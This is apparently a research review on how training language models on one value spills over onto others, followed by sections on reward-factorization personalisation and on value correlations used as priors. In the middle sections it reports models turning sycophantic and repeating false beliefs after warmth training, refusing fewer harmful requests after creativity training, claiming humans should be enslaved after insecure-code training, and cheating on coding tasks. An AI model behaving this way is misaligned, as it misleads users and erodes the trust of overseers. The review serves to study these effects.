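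They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios that set two of the 66 values against each other. In one, a user wants a plain yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, and has no time to check local conditions. A firm answer is more direct, while a hedged one is more honest about uncertainty. A language model scored how well each reply served a given value, from 0 to 1. The average over every scenario involving that value is its score, $a$ before the training and $a'$ after it. The effect on value $v_2$ of training on value $v_1$ is then

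$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

The effect of training on a value is the change in the model's score divided by the largest possible change in the same direction. Suppose a model scores 0.60 on honest feedback, and training it to avoid padding raises this to 0.70. The model gains 0.10 out of a possible 0.40, an effect of 0.25. If training it to respect users' choices instead lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.45, it would lose 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, an effect of −0.25. An effect of −1 would mean the model never acts on the value. These effects are the entries of the generalization matrix, which has a row for each value trained and a column for each value tested.

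On average, training closed 26% to 42% of the remaining gap on the target value, depending on the model and method. It also changed the model's scores on other values a lot. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the target value and 0.18, up or down, on the others. In the worst case, the model lost 79% of its score on an untargeted value. Chance explains little of this, because the scores of untargeted values moved by 0.10 on average, and each value appears in about 340 scenarios, enough to measure its score to within a few hundredths.

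The design would hardly detect transfer that made a model better behaved in every respect. The two values in a scenario recommend different actions, so a reply that serves one usually fails the other. The 66 scores therefore can't all rise together, just as a person's centred ratings can't. They are useful for showing which values fall when one rises.

### The same side effects in different models

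The side effects of teaching a model one value seem to depend more on the training method than on the model. Across the eight combinations of model and method, the generalization matrices had an average rank correlation of .76. The correlation was about .9 when the method was the same, even for models that came from different families or differed fourfold in size. It was only about .65 when the methods differed, even for the same model.

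The correlation of .9 may largely reflect different models reacting alike to the same examples. Every model that learned honest feedback through DPO trained on the same 4,000 pairs, and every model that learned it from examples trained on the same conversations. If the preferred responses in those pairs also happened to be longer or more cautious, all the models trained on them could have learned that too. The correlation of .65 is better evidence about the values themselves because it holds across two independent datasets.

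### Predicting side effects before training

Training hundreds of models takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues looked for easier ways to predict the matrix. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted the effect of training, with a rank correlation of .05. The similarity between their value vectors predicted it much better, at .45.

Descriptions of values can mislead because values that sound unrelated may call for similar replies. For example, "avoiding padding" and "helping with borderline requests" might both lead a model to leave out warnings. Comparing the text of replies for and against each value, instead of the descriptions, improved the predictions substantially, though value vectors still did better.

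No measure of similarity could have predicted the matrix perfectly. Two vectors have the same angle between them whichever comes first, but training on honesty may affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the resulting ceiling by correlating each matrix with a version that averages the effects in the two directions, which gave .89. If the effects in the two directions correlate at $r$ and vary equally, the ceiling should be

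$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}$$

A ceiling of .89 therefore implies an $r$ of roughly .6, so side effects are often lopsided.

A correlation of .45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of effects. That could help a developer decide which side effects to check for first, but it is far too weak to replace checking. Training a different model on the same data predicts the effects much better. *May research note* describes a pilot study with nine prohibitions that found a similar gap, with correlations of .32 for value vectors and about .63 for training another model. Better examples seem unlikely to close the gap, because vectors that Liu and colleagues computed from the DPO training pairs themselves were only slightly more accurate.

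This partly supports the premise that models learn along the same dimensions they use to represent values. The angles between vectors predict some of what training on one value does to the others, but not most of it. These angles are similar across models (an average correlation of .84).

### Do human categories fit?

If models organised values as people do, categories from psychology should group values with similar side effects. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of sorting values. LitmusValues has 16 categories and draws on theories of human values, including Schwartz's. Values in the Wild groups 266 values that researchers found in real conversations with Claude by the similarity of their descriptions. Liu and colleagues' own scheme, ValueMap, regroups those 266 values by the similarity of their vectors in a model. It has four groups:

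- attunement, which covers emotional support and healthy relationships
- rigour, which covers careful reasoning and good work
- stewardship, which covers the welfare of society and of third parties
- integrity, which covers professional norms and intellectual honesty

They sorted the 49 trained values by each scheme and checked whether values in the same category had similar rows in the generalization matrix. Each scheme's score is the number of standard deviations by which it beat random groupings of the same sizes. ValueMap scored 2.61, LitmusValues 1.62 and Values in the Wild 0.95. Human theory therefore helped somewhat in predicting which values would generalize alike, more than the wording of the values did but less than the model's own activity. The gap between ValueMap and LitmusValues also depended on the training. For the larger Olmo model trained with DPO, LitmusValues nearly matched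 ValueMap (2.12 against 2.15), but with fine-tuning on examples, LitmusValues scored below 1 for every model.

This doesn't test Schwartz's circle, because LitmusValues adapts theory about human values to AI systems, and the score ignores which categories should oppose each other. A fairer test would check whether the side effects of training on one value change from gains to losses as the other values get farther from it around the circle.

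The four groups may not be natural divisions either. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a smaller Qwen model, the new groups' agreement with the old ones was only .24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Yet the similarities between individual values correlated at .82 across the two models. We would expect this if values in models form a continuum that can be divided equally well in several places. Schwartz sees human values the same way.

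The pilot study mapped 20 values in an Olmo model, using a method close to the one behind Schwartz's circle. One axis separated duties to do good from duties to avoid harm. The other separated values that concern the model and its user, such as not claiming to be human, from values that concern wider society, such as free speech. Both axes are plausible for an assistant's values, but neither is one of Schwartz's.

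### Sets of similar values

Developers train models on many values at once, so Liu and colleagues also tested combinations. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, and called a set coherent if its values had similar vectors. To test each model's robustness, they inserted a reply that violated one of its values into the conversation, as though the model had written it. The user then answered "Tell me more". A robust model would return to its values instead of continuing to violate them.

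Models trained on more coherent sets were more robust, with a correlation of .43, and the correlation was higher on two other measures of robustness (.58 and .62). When coherence was measured from written descriptions, the correlation was only .12, which could easily be chance.

One likely reason is that similar values reinforce each other during training. All the sets had 12,000 preference pairs, but in a coherent set more of them push the model in the same direction. Another possible reason is that some kinds of value might be easier for a model to retain, and the most coherent sets probably draw several values from the same kind. But a developer can't simply choose the most coherent set, because it would leave out most of what an assistant needs. For example, a model trained only on six kinds of frankness might be very hard to talk out of being frank but unable to help someone in distress.

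### Related values, refusals and validation

Liu's study used scenarios that force a choice, while Arora and colleagues let models write freely and counted the values that appeared. They used DPO to train eight models from three families on 15 values, and gave them 6,360 writing tasks on political issues such as cryptocurrency regulation.

Related values often appeared together. Models trained on creativity also expressed innovation, those trained on justice expressed fairness and equality, and those trained on honesty expressed respect and transparency. But models that had already learned to follow requests most often expressed transparency, accountability and understanding after training on deception. Deception had only 1,780 training pairs, compared with 66,509 for empathy, so the new training was probably too weak to overcome what these models had learned before.

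These lists exaggerate transfer because they show the most common values after training, not the ones that increased. Empathy, understanding or respect appears in nearly every list. Justice and fairness are also nearly synonyms.

A more serious problem is that the models had help. In the main tests, the researchers also instructed each model to express the value it had learned. The table shows how often the target value appeared under each condition, averaged over the 15 values:

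| Model | Neither | Instruction only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, untuned | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2, tuned | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |
| Mistral, tuned | 2.8% | 42.9% | 4.5% | 48.8% |

In the tuned models, the instruction caused most of the change. The results on related values, refusals and validation all come from the condition that combined training with the instruction, so training may have caused only a small part of them in these models.

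The same caveat applies to the results on refusals. Arora and colleagues gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard safety test. Models trained on empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than before, and those trained on violence or deception refused less often. Training on creativity lowered refusals even more than training on violence, though the comparison isn't quite fair because creativity had about 48 times as many training pairs. Still, few people would call creativity a bad trait, and training on it made the models less safe. Perhaps a model trained to be creative treats a harmful request as an imaginative writing task.

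Training on any of the 15 values made the models express more validation and empathy. The cause is probably something the 15 versions shared, such as the preference datasets or the instruction to display a value, since values as different as violence, privacy and humour are unlikely to each lead to validation for separate reasons. Training a model on randomly chosen pairs from the same datasets would have helped to separate these explanations.

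### Warmth and factual errors

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, included a better control. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

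The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training added errors, especially when the user seemed vulnerable or mistaken:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
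| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

When the researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, concise style and trained three of the models on them, error rates rose by at most 3 points and in some cases fell by as much as 13. So fine-tuning in general didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Training for warmth made the models less accurate, a clear case of negative transfer, even though every training example was supposed to be as accurate as the original.

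Arora and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy after training on empathy or any other value. They attribute the difference from Ibrahim and colleagues' results to their own data, which came from datasets designed to improve models' answers. The two studies partly agree, since Ibrahim and colleagues also found no general decline on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop of 8.6 points on the knowledge test in the smallest model. Warmth did the most harm when a sad user stated a false belief, which Arora and colleagues didn't test.

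Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the link between warmth and error. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may have learned from human writing that warm speakers avoid contradicting others. People who rate chatbot replies may also reward warmth over correctness. In either case, the link comes from the data, and warmth doesn't require a model to get facts wrong. Training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a good therapist's replies, might make a model warm without making it less accurate, although Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this.

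### One dimension from bad to good

Emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly on one narrow task can make it behave badly elsewhere, suggests a much simpler structure. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then sometimes claimed that humans should be enslaved. If a model's traits all lay on one dimension from bad to good, training it to behave badly in any area would make all of them worse.

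The same account predicts that training on good behaviour in one area should improve behaviour in others. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They defined 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), and had a language model write difficult situations for each trait across 12 subjects. They trained a model by trial and reward, with these situations making up 5% of the training. A comparison model had the same amount of training without them.

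The model with the added situations did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other people had designed or that OpenAI already used, by 9.1 percentage points on average. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 and declined significantly on three. In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. For instance, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%.

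Rewarding the beneficial traits significantly improved the model on seven of ten evaluations, while rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations significantly improved it on none. More practice with difficult situations therefore doesn't explain the gains. Caution explains at most some of them. The model trained on beneficial traits refused more often on the alignment tests (24% against 13%), but it still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only questions that both models answered.

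Jagadeesh and colleagues also reproduced the harmful version. They trained a model to give bad medical advice, and its score fell by 0.35 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, and by 0.36 on a general test for misalignment. The side effect was about as large as the intended one. When the model had first received the beneficial training, the same harmful training lowered its HealthBench score by 0.31 but its misalignment test score by only 0.08. The harmful training still did almost as much damage in medicine, but the damage spread much less. The model used for comparison had not yet had any training by reward, so other parts of that training may explain some of the difference.

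The researchers conclude that well-aligned behaviour "may be relatively low-dimensional". Their training experiments support this better than their comparison of existing models does. In the comparison, they scored 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations, and a single component accounted for 28% of the variance, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. But the average correlation between two evaluations was .107. A model's position on the main component of the other evaluations had a correlation of .288 with its score on a new one, which explains about 8% of the variation. After the researchers adjusted for general ability, the correlation fell to .165, or about 3% of the variation.

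These results are compatible. Existing models differ in many ways, so a model's honesty is a poor predictor of whether it will cheat on a coding task. Training can still make a single model both more honest and less likely to cheat. Values can likewise go together across people or change together within a person, but for models, unlike for people, the evidence is stronger for values changing together.

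### What one dimension leaves out

The uneven effects of narrow training count against a single direction for goodness, unlike the length of a description of human values, as explained earlier. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training produces misalignment that is broad but varies from question to question. They could partly predict the results from the model's activity on each question before the narrow training. With a single dimension, some questions might still be more sensitive than others, but those differences would need a separate explanation.

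A single dimension also can't explain conflicts between good traits. Training models to be warm made them less accurate but left their refusals of harmful requests about the same, while training on creativity made models more willing to help with harm. All 66 values in the study by Liu and colleagues come from a document describing good behaviour, yet training on one sometimes sharply reduced another. The study's scenarios largely cancel out general goodness, and the remaining effects still formed a pattern that recurred across models, so there must be structure beyond the single dimension.

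This combination of a large shared dimension and trade-offs resembles people's value ratings, where the circle of values is clearest after centring removes the general tendency to rate everything highly. In models, the shared dimension might likewise be how well-behaved the assistant is overall, and trade-offs among good traits might be visible only when a test forces a choice. No study has yet measured both in the same trained models. Liu and colleagues' models would be suitable if someone scored each value separately in situations where it doesn't conflict with another.

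A different explanation covers both the broad effects and the conflicts. Jagadeesh and colleagues draw on the persona selection model, a proposal by researchers at Anthropic, which holds that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text and that later training selects one of them as the assistant. Someone who quietly hands over insecure code is probably careless or malicious in other ways, so training on such code favours a bad character. Someone who is very warm may be quick to reassure a friend who is wrong. Training on one trait would therefore also strengthen the traits that usually accompany it in the characters people write about. Good traits often occur together, as do bad ones, which would produce one large dimension. Conflicts would arise because a kind character can still be evasive and an imaginative one reckless.

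### From assistants to people

If this explanation is right, transfer in models is only indirect evidence about people, because it reflects which traits go together across people, or in stories about them, rather than what happens when one person changes. A model trained to be warm may start confirming false beliefs because warm people in its training text often do so, but a nurse can become warmer with patients over several years without becoming less accurate about their medicines.

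Something similar may have happened in the ranking experiment with Cardiff students. After reading about people who prize equality and tolerance, students might have pictured a certain type of person and answered as that person would. If so, students and models showed similar side effects because both had taken on a familiar character, and neither result shows what a lasting change in one value does to the others.

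The traits themselves are also very different. Schwartz's values are goals that can shape a career or a marriage, while many of the 66 are standards for writing a good reply, such as avoiding unnecessary clarifying questions. Arora and colleagues mention an earlier study that trained models on Schwartz's values, such as benevolence and achievement, but that study measured how safe the models were. Repeating the training and measuring all the other values would show whether side effects follow the circle. If they did, developers could use psychology to predict them, though the models might simply have learned the circle from what people write.

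## Learning one person's preferences from a few shared dimensions

Developers usually train an assistant on everyone's preferences at once, which works badly where people disagree. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question where 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer another. A shared reward model that always picks the majority's favourite disappoints 49% of people. A separate reward model for each person would avoid this but would need too much data. In tests in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a model that learned from one user's choices alone needed more than 500 comparisons to reach its full accuracy.

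Reward factorization assumes that people judge replies by the same few qualities and differ only in how much weight they give each. A system can then learn the qualities from many people and only the weights from a new user, so it needs far less data from that user.

### From choices to weights

User $i$'s reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_{ij}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

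Each $\phi_j$ is a scoring function shared by all users, $w_{ij}$ is the weight user $i$ gives it, and $J$ is the number of functions. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the user picks one over the other.

To learn the scoring functions, a developer collects choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each comparison. Each choice depends on the difference between the user's rewards for the two responses. If the formula is right, the full table of these differences has rank at most $J$, because $J$ weights describe each user and $J$ score differences describe each comparison. But the developer sees only which response each user picked, and most cells are empty.

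Shenfeld and colleagues' system, PReF, first finds a low-rank table that roughly matches the observed choices. It then adjusts the users' weights and a neural network that computes the scoring functions to make those choices as probable as possible. The network can score responses that aren't in the data. For a new user, PReF freezes the network and fits only that user's weights.

Suppose that there are two scoring functions, one for detail and one for warmth, and that a new user, Eva, makes three choices:

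| Comparison | First reply's lead in detail | First reply's lead in warmth | Eva's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | Second reply |
| 2 | +1 | +2 | First reply |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | Second reply |

If detail has weight $a$ and warmth has weight $b$, the reply Eva chose leads by $-2a + b$ in the first comparison, $a + 2b$ in the second and $-a + b$ in the third. Larger leads always make her choices more probable, so without a penalty the best weights would be infinite. PReF therefore penalizes large weights. With a penalty of half the sum of the squared weights, the best fit is about −0.36 for detail and 0.83 for warmth. These weights give Eva's three choices probabilities of 83%, 79% and 77%. They also give a 72% chance that she would pick a reply that led by two points on both qualities.

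The fitted weights look more certain than they are. All three leads are positive whenever $b$ is positive and $a$ lies between $-2b$ and $0.5b$, so Eva clearly likes warmth, but she might like detail a little or dislike it a lot. The third comparison didn't narrow this range. A choice between two equally warm replies, one more detailed than the other, would have been much more useful.

PReF chooses questions about the pairs of responses for which the remaining uncertainty about the weights matters most. In one test, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

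Learning the scoring functions themselves takes many people. Barreto and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new users' choices. Researchers can bring this bound down to zero by recruiting more people, but not by collecting more answers from the same people. For a fixed number of answers, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person, although a single answer gives very little information about that person's weights.

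### Accuracy on new users

Two other systems give the clearest comparisons with a shared reward model. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds a small set of scoring functions to an existing reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how uncertain each user's preferences are, using variational inference. Both require a user's weights to be positive and add up to 1.

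Both teams used the same three sources of data. In PRISM, about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' responses during live conversations. In the Reddit data, 40 annotators chose between summaries of posts, and half of them served as new users. The third source consists of simulated users, each of whom scores responses with a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of new users:

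| System | Users | Answers from each new user | Shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Variational method | PRISM | About 10 | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| LoRe | Reddit | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Variational method | Reddit | 50 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| LoRe | Simulated | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Variational method | Simulated | 9 | 90.5% | 95.1% |

For real people, three of the four gains are about two percentage points or less. The exception is LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM, but when Lee and colleagues ran LoRe themselves, it scored 59.7%, slightly below the shared model.

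The reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Bose and colleagues started from a large reward model that had already learned from human preferences, while Lee and colleagues started from a small general language model. Size alone probably doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the variational method still scored only about 61% on PRISM with a model 13 times larger. Until the discrepancy is explained, developers shouldn't count on a ten-point gain from four answers.

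It is also unclear how much predictions could still improve. The variational method got 38% of PRISM choices wrong, and some of those errors must come from people's own inconsistency. Asking participants to repeat some comparisons would show how many.

### Allowing for uncertainty

The variational method represents a user as a probability distribution over a space of preferences, rather than as a single point. It estimates a location and a margin of error from each of the user's answers, then combines these estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each scoring function also has a distribution in this space, and it gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's in both position and spread. The scoring functions' distributions are shared across users, so the method can use common patterns when it has only a few answers from someone.

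The method then makes a less confident prediction when the scoring functions disagree. Suppose that a user's weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and that one function favours reply A by 2 points while the other favours reply B by 1. The weighted lead for A is 0.8, which would normally give it a 69% chance. The weighted variance of the two functions' leads is 2.16, so the method divides 0.8 by

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi \times 2.16}{8}} \approx 1.36$$

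and the chance falls to 64%.

This improved calibration more than accuracy. On PRISM, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from .084 for the shared model to .027. On the Reddit data in the table, the gap didn't improve (.116 for the shared model and .122 for the variational method).

A well-calibrated system could ask another question when its uncertainty is high, instead of guessing. But the method treats varied tastes as uncertainty. It assigned more uncertainty to a user whose ten choices reflected five styles than to one whose ten choices reflected two. The first user may like different styles on different occasions, and asking more questions wouldn't remove that variety.

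### Is the gain really personal?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and technology at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer made 15 choices, from which PReF learned their weights on the shared dimensions, and then 15 more between GPT-4o's default reply and a personalised one. The personalised replies won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), though a personalised model can beat a shared one for reasons unrelated to the individual. Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised replies, while others were close to indifferent.

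The personalised replies were revisions of the default ones, and PReF picked the best from a large pool, so some may have been better for everyone. Showing volunteers a reply that PReF had picked for someone else would have separated any general improvement from the effect of personalisation.

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared methods for choosing an explanation of why a product or place would suit a particular user of Amazon, Yelp or Google. A language model read a summary of the user and wrote 64 candidate explanations. Each method picked one, and the researchers scored it by how closely its wording matched what the user had written.

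PReF and LoRe fitted weights for each user from labelled comparisons based on up to eight of that user's earlier reviews. Ma and colleagues' ranking model had only the summary and no comparisons from the user. It had learned what a good match looks like from other users' texts. On the Amazon data it scored .264, compared with .260 for PReF and .250 for LoRe, and it also beat both on the Yelp and Google data. A method that takes the user's labelled examples as input, without fitting weights, scored slightly higher than all three, at .269.

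When the researchers gave each user someone else's fitted weights, the trained methods' scores changed by at most .0008, so the weights were adding almost no personalization. Ma and colleagues think this is because the language model had already tailored all 64 candidates to the user's summary, which left little for the weights to add.

This result is stronger evidence about that task than about people's values, because no one chose between the explanations and the labels came from overlap in wording. The swap is still a good test, and it would be especially useful for LoRe's result on PRISM. If another participant's weights also gave 71%, the gain couldn't come from information about the individual.

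### Where the scoring functions come from

Earlier work suggests that a system learns values faster if its measure of how similar actions are already matches people's. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values (2023)*, agents learned ten kinds of value judgement, one at a time. The score they received for each action came from the average rating of 20 people. Each agent used its similarity measure to guess the ratings of actions it hadn't tried. If it had learned that reading a friend's diary was bad, for example, it could guess that reading their messages was bad too. Agents with more human-like similarity measures generally learned faster, made fewer harmful choices along the way and did better on new actions.

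The exception was judging how difficult a task is, where a human-like similarity measure didn't significantly help with new cases. The researchers suggest that these ratings depend more on the individual than on a shared notion of difficulty. In a control test where the agents had to learn about length, a measure based on length worked better than the human-like one. So human-like similarity helps with values in particular, not with every task.

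Those agents transferred what they learned from one action to another, but not from one value to another. They also learned average judgements, and a representation that predicts the average well can miss how people differ. For example, Barreto and colleagues found that adapting an ordinary shared reward model to each user by retraining only its last layer did no better than leaving it unadapted. When they instead learned 32 scoring functions from data that recorded who had made each choice, ten answers from a new user were enough to predict about 70% of that user's other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten answers in a prompt, did no better than chance.

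These users were simulated and had odd tastes. Each liked or disliked 13 features of the text, such as its length or the number of adverbs, so the language models' general knowledge of people was little help. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models, which reflect the average preferences of real groups, as simulated users. Their method matched or beat the shared model in most of those tests.

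In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) got good results without knowing who had made each choice. For each of 550,000 preference pairs, they subtracted a model's representation of the rejected response from its representation of the chosen one, then ran a principal component analysis on the differences. They used each component as a scoring function and weighted the top 100 by how well each one fitted a handful of new choices.

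With five choices to learn from, this raised accuracy from 71% to 90% on a test of qualities such as humour and scientific rigour. Using 100 random directions instead raised it to 85%, so most of the gain came from having many directions to choose from rather than from finding the right ones. With a larger model, random directions accounted for only about a third of the gain.

Each "user" in Luo and colleagues' tests was a quality, such as humour, rather than a person. In the humour test, the funnier response was always the right answer, so five examples could reveal the rule. Real people are less consistent. The components also describe how chosen responses differ from rejected ones, rather than how people differ from one another. If everyone preferred correct answers, correctness could still produce a large component, but it wouldn't help tell people apart.

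### How many dimensions, and of what?

The number of scoring functions that works best is a poor guide to how many dimensions people's preferences have. PReF did best with six on simulated PRISM users. The variational method did best with eight on the Reddit data and twelve on PRISM, while Luo and colleagues' gains levelled off at about a hundred.

Some of these numbers reflect how researchers built their simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues created 84 users by giving each one two traits from a list of seven opposed pairs, such as verbose or concise and formal or informal. PReF used eight functions on these data and recovered several of the original contrasts, which shows that the method can find dimensions the researchers built in. Similarly, the users who mix ten reward models can't differ along more than ten dimensions. In the most diverse version of these data, which the table above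 uses, nearly every user follows just one of the ten, so nine answers are plenty for the system's main task of working out which one.

PReF's result on PRISM also relies on simulated choices, although PRISM's participants were real people. No two participants judged the same pair of responses, so PReF couldn't fill in its table from the original data. Shenfeld and colleagues instead had GPT-4o read participants' profiles and choose on their behalf, with 50 simulated users for each prompt. Accuracy improved little beyond six functions. But Suchecki and Florès found with European survey data that attitudes are more strongly correlated in people simulated by language models than in real people, so the real participants may need more than six functions.

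With PRISM participants' own choices, the variational method's accuracy peaked at twelve functions and then declined slightly. That peak depends on the amount of data as well as on people's preferences. With about ten answers per person, a system can't reliably estimate many weights, even if each one stands for a real difference, so the best number of functions can be lower than the number of ways people differ. It can also be higher. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment, users differed on exactly 13 features, but accuracy held up across different populations only when the system learned at least 32 functions.

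Most of the functions that researchers have managed to name describe style. Lee and colleagues had a language model label their functions, and the labels included "conversational and natural", "direct and structured" and "empathetic and principled". Only the last sounds much like a value. Knowing that someone prefers structured answers might be useful, but it probably reveals little about whether they put tradition before self-direction.

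We should be careful even with these labels, because different sets of functions can make identical predictions. In Eva's case, we could replace detail and warmth with their sum and difference, adjust her weights, and predict the same choices. We can therefore use the data to learn which differences between replies matter to people, but not to establish that "detail" is one of the basic dimensions.

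LoRe and the variational method allow less of this freedom because their weights must be positive and add up to 1. But this means they can't represent a user's dislike of detail with a negative weight. They need one function that rewards detail and another that rewards brevity, so they may use two functions for what psychologists would count as one dimension.

### Topics the user hasn't discussed

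Reward factorization assumes that a person's preferences carry over from one topic to another. If Eva tends to choose warm replies about recipes, the system will give warmth a high weight and use the same weight when she asks about immigration or a medical diagnosis. This works only if her tastes are similar across topics, and she may want a blunt reply about a lump in her neck even if she likes warm ones about her cooking.

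A scoring function takes both the prompt and the response as input, so it can account for the topic. One function could reward warm answers about cooking and blunt answers about health. But this would treat the two preferences as a package that everyone holds to a greater or lesser degree. If people's tastes about cooking and health varied independently, the system would need a separate function for each. The number of functions and the number of questions for each new user would then grow with the number of topics.

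The tests of these systems don't show how often this happens. Bose and colleagues randomly split each PRISM participant's conversations into a learning set and a test set, so both could cover the same topics. The Reddit annotators only compared summaries. Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on new prompts, but also chose them at random. Luo and colleagues learned people's preferences about humour from their choices about humour. High accuracy in any of these tests could come entirely from transfer within a topic.

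A better test would fit a person's weights on conversations about some topics, such as work and hobbies, and use them to predict that person's preferences on others, such as abortion or religion. It should compare these predictions with those from a shared model and from another user's weights. Matching the responses for length and tone would also help, so that a general liking for short replies couldn't be mistaken for transfer between values.

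In the survey test by Jiang and colleagues, a person's answers in one category didn't, on average, help GPT-4o predict their answers in another, which gives some reason to expect modest results from reward factorization. It might do better on style than on substance, since someone who likes short answers about gardening probably likes them about tax too.

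## How correlated and opposed values help or harm personalisation

When a system has little data about a user, it can fill the gaps with a prior, a starting guess based on data about other people. Correlations between values can supply this prior.

### Correlation as a prior

Suppose tradition and self-direction correlate at −.4, close to the −.43 that Schwartz found between power and universalism. On a standardised scale, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the best straight-line prediction multiplies the known score by the correlation. Farah scores 2 on tradition, so the system predicts −0.8 for her self-direction.

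Among people with Farah's tradition score, self-direction scores vary widely around that guess, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.4^2} \approx 0.92$. If the scores follow a bell curve, 19% of these people are above average on self-direction.

The guess still helps on average, but it makes the system less accurate for people with unusual combinations of values. Among people with Farah's tradition score, the average squared error is 0.84 with the guess and 1.48 if the system assumes that everyone is average. The guess is closer than 0 to the true self-direction score only for people who score below −0.4, about two-thirds of the group, and the other third would be better off if the system inferred nothing. For the one in five who are above average on self-direction, the guess raises the average squared error from 0.44 to 1.88.

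### The break-even rule

The correlation may also be wrong for the user's group. Let $a$ be the correlation the system assumes and $r$ the true one. If $x$ is the known value and $y$ the unknown one, both standardised within the group, the average squared error is

$$E[(y - ax)^2] = 1 - 2ar + a^2$$

Inferring nothing gives an error of 1, so the inference helps only if $a^2 < 2ar$, that is, if the true correlation $r$ has the same sign as the assumed correlation $a$ and is more than half its size.

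| Assumed correlation | Error if the truth is −.4 | If −.2 | If 0 | If +.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −.4 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.32 |
| −.2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| 0 (no inference) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Assuming a correlation of −.4 between the two values lowers the squared error by 16% for users from a group where that is the true correlation, but raises it by 16% for users from a group where the values are unrelated. A cautious designer could assume −.2 instead, which would keep three-quarters of the gain where the true correlation is −.4 and cause a quarter of the harm where it is 0.

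By this rule, priors based on opposed values transfer better between countries than priors based on neighbouring values. In the samples that Rudnev and colleagues collected, self-transcendence and self-enhancement, which are opposed, correlated at −.56 on average and at −.26 in the weakest case. A system that assumed −.56 everywhere would do worse than no inference only where the correlation was weaker than −.28, and then only slightly. The correlation between openness and self-enhancement, which are neighbours, ranged from −.36 to .60. Assuming .60 where the true correlation is −.36 would raise the error 79% above that of no inference.

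Language models exaggerate the links between psychological traits, as they do the links between values and attitudes. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to one questionnaire and asked them to predict the same students' answers to six others, on subjects such as empathy and loneliness. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the correlations in the predicted answers were roughly 1.2 to 1.4 times as strong as those in the students' own answers, even after a correction for noise in the human data.

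If a system assumed a correlation 1.4 times too strong, it would still keep 84% of the possible gain. It would do worse than no inference only if it more than doubled the true correlation. A model's answers can also be strongly correlated without its guesses being too extreme. The best guess of how much someone values self-direction, based only on how much they value tradition, would correlate perfectly with tradition because it leaves out everything else that makes people differ. This may be why *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found that models that amplified the correlations more also predicted people better.

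### Compatible values save questions but blur priorities

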